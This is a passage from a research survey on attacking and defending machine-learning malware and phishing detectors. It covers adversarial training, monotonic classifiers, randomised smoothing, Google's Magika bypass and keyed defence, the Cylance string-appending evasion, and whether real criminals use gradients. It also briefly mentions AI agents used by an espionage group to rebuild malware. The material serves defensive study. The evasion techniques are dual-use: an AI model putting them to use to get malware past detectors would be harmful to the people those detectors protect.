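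Dyrmishi and colleagues advise trying unrealistic examples, but say that if a few do not help, more never will. Three tasks are weak evidence for "never". The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. They also retrained the forest once, whereas they added new attacks throughout the botnet models' training. Either choice may have contributed to the PGD examples' failure to help, though examples from a genetic attack that respected known limits on the feature values did not help either.

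The 100% botnet result is also weaker than it looks. The "realistic" attack kept the feature values consistent with one another, but nobody sent the traffic. Training on examples from this attack lowered one measure of ordinary performance on the Virut data from 80 to 72 (guessing would score 50), while training on PGD examples lowered it only to 79. For Windows malware, training on AIMED's files raised accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

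The 95% for Windows malware comes from testing the model against the same attack it was trained on. *REPLICANT* includes a harder test on seven types of Android classifier. The researchers hardened each one in 15 rounds of attack and retraining, using either their learned agent or the greedy method of Pierazzi's group, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. They then attacked each hardened classifier with both methods, with full access to the model. The table gives the average share of malware that evaded detection, measured on feature values as before.

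| Hardened with | Attacked by the learned agent | Attacked by the greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned agent** | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| **Greedy method** | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The random forest hardened with the greedy method let through 7.8% of malware when attacked with the greedy method, but 77.4% when attacked by the agent. A defender who tested it only with the attack used in training would have badly overestimated its robustness. The researchers attribute the agent's better results to variety, because it contributes every successful disguise it finds while learning, whereas the greedy method keeps reusing the same few pieces of code.

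Hardening with the agent lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. The random forest lost 1.5 points, and Sec-SVM, which already limited its weights for robustness, lost 18.

A more serious limit appeared when the attacker could use code that the defender had not trained on. The researchers hardened classifiers using half of the available pieces of code. An agent restricted to the same half got 8.7% of malware past them, but one that could use all the pieces got 91.3% past. Real attackers choose their own changes, so a defender is unlikely to have trained on all of them.

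Ordinary updates can also undo the hardening. Over three years, a fixed attacker evaded hardened classifiers about 0.1% of the time without updates, but the classifiers' F1 score averaged only 29.5 because apps had changed. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised the score to 47.9, but it also raised the attacker's success rate to 19.4%. Adding a new round of attacks to each update gave a score of 49.0 and an evasion rate of 0.6%. That is the best published combination of the two, but the attacker in this test never adapted to the updated classifiers, and one that trained against each new version would probably do better.

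### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a feature value rises, so if every feature of *x*′ is at least as large as the same feature of *x*, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*). If the attacker can add features but cannot remove existing ones, as the defender assumes, padding cannot hide malware that the classifier catches.

The simplest way to make the six-feature detector monotonic is to set its three negative weights to zero. The threshold stays at 2.5.

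| Program | Original score | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Malware** | 4.5, flagged | 4.5, flagged |
| **Malware with all three additions** | 2.0, accepted | 4.5, flagged |
| **Harmless program with an autostart entry, network calls, version information and a graphical library** | 1.0, accepted | 3.0, flagged |

The detector now catches the padded malware but wrongly flags the harmless program, because the version information and the graphical library no longer count in its favour. Raising the threshold to 3.1 would clear the harmless program, but the attacker could then get the malware through by unpacking it, which lowers its score to 3.0.

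In practice, a designer would retrain the model under the constraint and get better weights than these. But if a harmless program has every feature of some malware and a few more, a monotonic classifier must still score it at least as high as the malware, however the classifier is trained.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, reduced the problem by choosing features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. An attacker can import an unused function but cannot easily remove one that the malware needs, so imports are suitable. Metadata in a program's header is easy to change either way, so they dropped it. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to strip but hard to obtain, so it can safely count in a program's favour. If the harmless program in the example had such a signature, with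 a weight of −1.0, its score would fall from 3.0 to 2.0 and it would pass. Malware could lower its score this way only with a stolen or fraudulently obtained signature.

Incer and colleagues kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector and trained decision trees on data from more than a million programs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monotonic classifier caught 62% of malware in a test that followed the order in which files had appeared. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, a loss they call the cost of security. That loss reflects both the dropped features and the constraint on the model, so the constraint alone may reduce detection by less.

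Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by starting with a neural network that had no negative weights and then relaxing the restriction. But any negative weight that training restores may let an attacker lower a file's malware score by adding content to it.

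*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves more generally that, with suitable processing of the features, every classifier robust against a given set of changes can be expressed as a monotonic one. The designer's main problem is therefore to find features that suit the constraint and still separate malware from harmless files. Histograms are usually unsuitable because adding to a file can reduce most of the features. For example, if a detector records what share of a file's bytes has each value, appending zeros lowers the share of every other value. The paper proposes ERDALT, which learns how to process the features and trains a monotonic classifier at the same time.

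The most promising recent design comes from Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*. They point out that linear detectors and most neural ones begin by adding up the contributions of an app's features, which lets harmless features cancel suspicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum instead. A text model turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into a set of signals. For each signal *j*, MalSets keeps only the largest value found among the app's features *S*:

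*r*ⱼ(*S*) = max over *s* ∈ *S* of *φ*ⱼ(*s*).

The final score is a weighted sum of the highest feature value for each signal, with no negative weights. Suppose an app's features have the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for one signal, and an attacker adds two features with values of −0.5. The sum of the values would fall from 1.2 to 0.2, but the maximum would stay at 0.9.

The text model also lets MalSets use features that did not exist when it was trained. In the data Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never occurred in the training year. The usual fixed list of 10,000 features covered a median of only 27% of an app's features.

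Five attacks, each allowed to add up to 100 pieces of harmless code, failed to hide any malware that MalSets had detected before the changes. This result was certain if the software matched the proof, because the attacks only added features. Herzog and colleagues also report that MalSets performed as well on unaltered apps as the best detectors without this protection, and had the highest F1 score of all the detectors under attack. If others confirm this, security against additions may reduce performance by much less than the 13% of 2018.

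The tests covered only Android, and Herzog and colleagues excluded removal and obfuscation. Microsoft explains that an attacker facing a monotonic model has to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones. That is harder, but an attacker who can rebuild a program is not limited to additions, and the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had agents that altered and rebuilt its malware.

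### Voting on incomplete copies of a file

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that also covers removals, but only up to a limited number of changes. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a vote. RS-Del, the version by Huang and colleagues, makes the copies by deleting each byte with probability *p* and trains the underlying network on files altered in the same way.

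Suppose an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces *r* bytes. With probability *p*ʳ, the random deletion removes every byte that differs between the original file and the altered one, so the attacker's work has no effect on that copy. The share of copies that the network calls malicious can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. If that share was *μ* for the original file and a majority decides, the verdict cannot change as long as

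*μ* − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ ½.

With *p* = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, this holds for up to 138 bytes. The actual guarantee is slightly weaker because the detector estimates *μ* from a sample of copies, which leaves a small chance of error.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. The table shows the results on one of their two collections of Windows programs.

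| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of changed bytes covered |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 98.9% | No guarantee |
| **97%** | 97.4% | 22 |
| **99%** | 98.1% | 68 |
| **99.5%** | 96.5% | 137 |
| **99.9%** | 83.7% | 688 |

The network classifies programs surprisingly well from one byte in 200. Accuracy fell further on the other collection, taken from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes gave a guarantee covering the same 68 changes but lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. The method also needs about a thousand runs of the network per file, which is a lot for a scanner that checks a million files a day.

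Attackers have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious, so the defender can shift the voting threshold towards labelling files as malware. This raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy.

A guarantee of 128 bytes is meaningful for signatures, since Huang and colleagues ran a set of signature rules on sample programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer bytes than that. But the attack by Kolosnjaji's group on MalConv appended 10,000 bytes. To cover that many, RS-Del would have to delete about 99.993% of each file, leaving roughly 70 bytes of a one-megabyte program. An attacker who can append without limit can exceed any guarantee the designer chooses.

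An attack that exceeds the certified distance does not necessarily succeed. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and four of them typically went well beyond that distance. The smoothed model still had the lowest rate of successful attacks in four of the six cases. For one attack with no known defence, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points. However, this robustness was measured rather than proven, so a stronger attack could overturn it.

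*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes removing whole stretches of a file and classifying the chunks that remain. If an attacker hides a block of data in one place, the block affects only the chunks that overlap it. Huang and colleagues object to a similar chunk-based design because many published attacks change several parts of a file. Appended data can also form new chunks, which may outvote the original ones unless the design limits their influence.

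Defenders can count changes in larger units than bytes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* measures distance by the tree structure of a PDF and keeps the certified distance small to avoid more false positives. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) extends smoothing to groups of features, by hiding some of them and adding noise, so that it can work with any type of classifier. One change to a group may correspond to thousands of bytes, so such a guarantee is more useful against padding. The guarantee still covers only a limited number of changes, and the designer has to show that real edits stay within that limit.

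### Ensembles, secrecy and behaviour

An ensemble combines several models on the assumption that a change which fools one will not fool most of the others. Attacks that transfer between models weaken that assumption. Incer and colleagues note that MalGAN evaded a voting ensemble as well as individual classifiers. In the black-box tests of *REPLICANT*, a random forest, itself an ensemble, looked fairly resistant to the greedy method, which succeeded with 66% of the malware when it used a well-matched surrogate. The learned agent succeeded with 93%.

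An ensemble's false positive rate depends on its voting rule. If five models each flag 0.1% of harmless files and the product blocks any file that at least one model flags, the rate can reach 0.5%. Requiring a majority usually lowers it, but an attacker then needs to evade only three models instead of all five.

Hiding a model's details does not reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that knowledge of the defender's features is critical to transfer attacks, and suggested keeping the features secret, for example by choosing them at random. The *REPLICANT* experiments give an idea of how much this would help. The agent's success rate fell from 96.6% to 78.8% when its surrogate used different features from the target, and to 73%, with more than twice as many queries, when the design and training year also differed.

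Secrecy worked better against attackers who could not adapt. Samples crafted on the surrogate evaded a well-matched target 59% of the time and a completely different one 41% of the time. The three feature sets in these tests overlapped heavily, and one was a subset of another, so an attacker who guessed the features less well would presumably do worse. Choosing features at random could hide more, but it may also discard useful ones and so reduce accuracy.

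Behavioural features rely on malware having to do certain things to cause harm, and doing them while the detector is monitoring it. Some behaviour is hard to avoid, such as reading the files that the malware is meant to steal. But an attacker can change the addresses a program contacts by using another server, so Incer and colleagues dropped those addresses as features. Running every file in a sandbox takes far longer than reading it, and malware that stays inactive there reveals little.

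*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonic constraint to behavioural features. Each new line in a program's execution log can raise the probability that the program is malicious but cannot lower it, even if the activity looks harmless. The detector can therefore stop a program as soon as the probability crosses the threshold, without waiting for later activity.

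This protection depends on which features the detector takes from the log. If they are sequences of actions, an attacker can break them up with filler actions, as in Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack. Incer and colleagues left out sequences of Windows calls partly for this reason. A detector that records each action separately avoids the problem but loses information about order, and an attacker may still reach a similar goal through different actions.

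## Tests on deployed products and the conduct of real attackers

Most of the experiments described so far attacked a single model that researchers had trained themselves. Published tests of whole commercial products are rare, and one of the most detailed concerns Gmail.

### A file-type model inside Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages because running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). It first runs a quick check for known signatures. If that finds nothing, file-type detectors classify the file, and Gmail sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes as open-source software. It reads only 1,536 bytes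 of a file (the first, middle and last 512) and chooses among 113 file types.

Magika identifies file types, not malware. But an attacker who makes it misclassify a malicious PDF can send the file to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs. Causing this error may be much easier than evading the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had warned that they did not design it to resist attacks. Gmail adopted it because it recognised many file types better than older tools, and Google reported that 11% more files reached specialised scanners as a result.

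At the time, the published version of Magika had the same weights as the one in Gmail, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted other researchers' method for attacking language models. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the most promising bytes, tries many replacements, and keeps the one that misleads the model most.

They first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type, and let the attack change any byte. Five changes were enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases, but many of the altered files would no longer have opened. They then limited the attack to bytes that can change without affecting how the file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. In seven common formats, 13 of these changes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

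Making Magika misclassify a file was not enough to get malware through Gmail. Gmail blocked any file whose name ended in ".exe", and it appeared to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The researchers therefore removed the extension from the file name. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, and altered it so that older file-type tools would not recognise it either. Gmail then delivered it to a second account that they controlled.

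A file without an extension is less useful to a criminal. The PDF opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to add the extension by hand. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack on only one file and reported no separate result for that file without the altered bytes. The demonstration is good evidence that malware could use this method, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

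### A secret key for the defender

Google could not take back the published model, so the researchers looked for a private version that would resist attacks prepared on the public one. They assumed that the attacker knew the defence, had similar training data and could train many surrogates, but did not have the private model's weights or any secret settings.

| Private version | Result |
|---|---|
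| **Same design, trained again** | Changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time with one surrogate. More surrogates brought the attack close to its white-box success. |
| **Different architecture** | The attacker had to change more bytes, but a varied set of surrogates made up for part of this. |
| **Reads different parts of the file** | An attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates succeeded more than 90% of the time. |
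| **Public model retrained so that its gradients differ from the private model's** | The attack worked again once the attacker retrained surrogates in the same way. |
| **Adversarial training** | The model became more robust to small changes, but attacks succeeded almost every time once they exceeded the number of bytes used in training. |

Adversarial training also made the model less accurate. Without it, the model correctly identified the type of 99% of unaltered files. Training on attacks that changed 10 bytes lowered this to 97%, and training on 15-byte attacks lowered it to below 90%. These errors are misidentified file types, not false malware alarms, but they would cause a service as large as Gmail to send many attachments to the wrong scanner.

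The defence that Google deployed scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that mixes each block of 16 bytes with a key over several rounds. Full encryption would leave the model no patterns to learn, so the defence uses a single round. A model trained on the scrambled bytes can still recognise file types, while an attacker without the key can't tell how changing a byte will affect what the model reads. One round added less than a microsecond per file and had little effect on accuracy, which fell considerably when more rounds were used.

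An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary model errors that would have occurred without a well-prepared attack.

The defence relies on secrecy, which Barreno and colleagues distrusted. But a random key is a much better secret than a list of features, because an attacker can't guess it from knowing how similar detectors work. If the key leaked, Google would presumably have to train a new model, since the old one works only on bytes scrambled with that key.

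Nasr and colleagues do not claim to have stopped every attack that transfers. An attacker who has the weights and the key, or who can make a large number of queries, could still defeat the model. Changing many bytes at random sometimes works too. They concede that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because a criminal could change more. They did not check that the malware still worked, except for the files in their demonstration.

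### Cylance and Kaspersky

In 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus product with a much simpler method. Its researchers could examine the product's engine and model directly, so they had far more access than a black-box attacker. According to Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database, the model relied heavily on strings, the readable text inside a file, and was strongly biased towards files that resembled one video game. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of exceptions, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

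Skylight appended strings from the game to malware. Cylance's product then accepted all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance denied that the method was a universal bypass, and SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the problem while preparing an update. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, put the success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. CERT/CC judged that the attack took little effort at either rate, because attackers can append text without rewriting the malware.

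The attack was essentially the same as the good-word attack on spam filters that Lowd and Meek had described 14 years earlier. The attacker apparently had good words to use because of an attempt to reduce false positives.

Kaspersky's researchers tested one of the company's own malware detectors, whose model ran on Kaspersky's servers. The customer's computer calculated the features and sent them to the model, so an attacker could learn the features but not the weights. The researchers prepared malware using a surrogate model, and most of it evaded the real one, according to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

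### The claim that real attackers guess

Researchers carried out all three of these attacks, and criminals may work differently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that they do. The group included people who had developed sophisticated attacks themselves, such as Hyrum Anderson, who helped create gym-malware, and Fabio Pierazzi, who led the work on transplanting code into Android apps. The idea grew out of a July 2022 research seminar, where participants from industry kept saying that real attackers guess.

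The argument has two premises. The first is that attackers face a whole system, not just a model, and may not even know that a model has judged their input. The second is that attackers want to make money, so they choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders likewise spend their money on the most probable threats. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces, rather than calculating an adversarial example.

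Academic research has mostly ignored these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Apruzzese's group supports the argument with three case studies. For the first, they searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to examine by hand. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the phishers had used tricks that are decades old, and the group found no sign that anyone had used gradients. Yuan, Hao and colleagues later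 studied 100 of the evasive pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) and mentioned blurry logos and added background patterns.

This sample could easily have missed the best attacks, because it consisted of pages whose scores were close to the threshold. Biggio's group designed its attack on PDF detectors to get the lowest possible score. If a similar attack succeeded against the phishing detector, the detector would accept the page with a score far below the threshold, and no expert would examine it.

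The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. All four combine machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't give spammers an immediate answer. These features explain why a gradient attack would be difficult, but the published description doesn't show how the few successful spammers got through.

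The third case is a phishing competition held in 2021, in which contestants had to get pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much time an attack takes, though researchers commonly use it to measure the effort involved. The competition is weaker evidence about the use of gradients, because the contestants could not see the model and would have needed a surrogate to calculate any.

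*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about network intrusion detection. It argues that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that the features constrain one another. It cites Apruzzese's work for the lack of real cases and offers no new search for them.

### Whether evasive pages still fool people

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. If the changes that fool the detector also make the page look suspicious, the attacker may gain nothing. Yuan and colleagues tested this by asking 470 people in the United States to judge screenshots of 15 web pages each. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among legitimate ones, and the other half saw evasive phishing pages.

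The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves to get past a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing with a 4% false positive rate. They added typing errors, placed small images at the bottom of the page, made the password visible as the user typed it, or changed the background. They also used 28 of the real pages from Apruzzese's first case study.

Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 85% of the pages with typing errors. They recognised 50% to 56% of the pages with the other three changes, which is not significantly different from the rate for ordinary pages. Few people noticed a new background, although it changed much more of the page than a typing error did.

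The real evasive pages were recognised more often than ordinary phishing pages, at 63%. The researchers had no unaltered versions to compare them with, so the pages may have been easier to recognise because they were badly made, not because of the criminals' evasive tricks.

A phishing page can be worth the criminal's effort even if most people recognise it as fake. Suppose a detector stops 98% of ordinary phishing pages and half the people who see the rest are deceived. Then about 1% of attempts succeed. If a page with typing errors always gets past the detector, and 15% of people miss the errors, 15% of attempts succeed. The real rates would be lower, because misjudging a screenshot is not the same as entering a password, but getting past the detector would still be a large advantage.

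The participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues did not tell participants this in an earlier study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023). They used 18 pages that had got past one component of a real detector, but included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Yuan and colleagues also argue that people who don't know the purpose of a study may give unreliable answers.

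### How much access outsiders have

Whether attackers can use the methods in research papers depends on what they can access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about one in seven of them in cybersecurity.

Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model. Many more described systems that let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the model, and 34.6% were open to black-box evasion. The number of queries an outsider could make was usually either very small or unlimited.

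| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published black-box attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36.5% | – |
| **Fewer than 100** | 15.6% | 2 |
| **100 to 1,000** | 4.8% | 8 |
| **1,000 to 100,000** | 7.4% | 1 |
| **More than 100,000** | 1.1% | 0 |
| **Unlimited** | 15.5% | – |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. Few systems set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks in the comparison need, but these attacks also work on systems that allow unlimited queries. Newer attacks need less access, and REPLICANT's limit of 20 queries would fit within the limits of many of the stricter systems.

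Poisoning research also tends to assume that attackers have more access to training data than is realistic. The attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, but only 6.6% of the practitioners said that outsiders could reach their training data. Grosse and colleagues add that an attacker might still tamper with public sources from which a company collects its data. This criticism applies less to malware detection than to the field as a whole, because the backdoors by Severi's and Yang's groups needed much less poisoned data and security companies accept files from strangers.

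The figures probably also understate attackers' access to security products. The questionnaire treated a company's clients separately from outsiders, but a criminal can become a client by buying the product. Skylight could study Cylance's model inside the product, even though the model's weights were not public as Magika's were.

### Whether the claim holds

Known attacks mostly fit the idea that criminals guess. The Russian espionage group's agents worked by trial and error, and malware authors copied prompt injections from one another. As far as published reports show, none of them calculated a gradient. Skylight's researchers also bypassed Cylance without one.

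Evidence that nobody uses gradients is much harder to find. An analyst can't tell from a changed byte whether the attacker chose it with a gradient or by trial and error, and a file that evades every detector may never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove their claim, and they call for forensic methods to identify adversarial examples. Until such methods exist, researchers can't tell whether the lack of known cases means that these attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed.

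Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases where a gradient-based attack suits the attacker, but argue that Gmail was one. The usual way to hide malware from a good scanner is to disguise its code, which takes skill and a lot of work. With Magika, an attacker could download the exact model Gmail used, run an adapted version of a published attack, and leave the malicious code alone. Whoever changed the bytes would not need to know how the malware worked.

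This is a convincing account of when a gradient attack would take little effort, but a less convincing prediction of what criminals would have done. They would still have had to remove the file extension and hope that the victim could open the file. Many would probably have found it easier to send a link to malware stored elsewhere.

Public models make gradient attacks more attractive, and companies use these models widely. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they took models from third parties and trained them further. Further training changes the weights, but an attack prepared on the public model may still work on the retrained one.

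Expertise may also have become easier to obtain since 2022. Apruzzese's group rightly counted human effort as a large part of what an attack requires, but an AI agent that can rebuild and test malware could presumably also run a published gradient attack. No public report describes a criminal doing so. For now, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that simple methods are often enough and defenders should expect them first. It does not justify ignoring evasion, because a lucky guess can exploit the same weakness in a classifier as a gradient attack.

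### Ordinary security before robust models

Even if attackers can evade a model, making it robust may not be the best use of a company's money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should first improve the security around the model. Companies can restrict who may submit inputs, add rules that do not use machine learning, retrain regularly, and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. Against poisoning, they can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label. This would reveal later tampering but would not stop a stranger from submitting a misleading file.

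They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

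*z* = *A* × *p*.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This threshold excludes the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

The formula suggests that the Gmail study's adversarial training with 10-byte attacks, which lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 2% of files. But this threshold depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the same training is worthwhile once about one file in 5,000 is an attack. The secret key avoids most of this trade-off because it lowers accuracy so little.

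The argument is weakest for companies that sell security products. Attackers constantly send inputs to a malware detector, a single missed file can do great damage, and customers receive copies that an attacker can study. Raff and colleagues recognise this. They reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that ordinary measures could have dealt with most of them, but they regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable answers to the Cylance bypass. They also advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to consider robustness. Model theft is another reason to consider it, since it gives the thief white-box access.

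They expect robustness to become more worthwhile for other companies as ordinary security improves. Once stealing a password or exploiting a bug is harder, fooling the model may become the easiest way in, so they recommend including robustness in long-term plans even where it is not yet justified.
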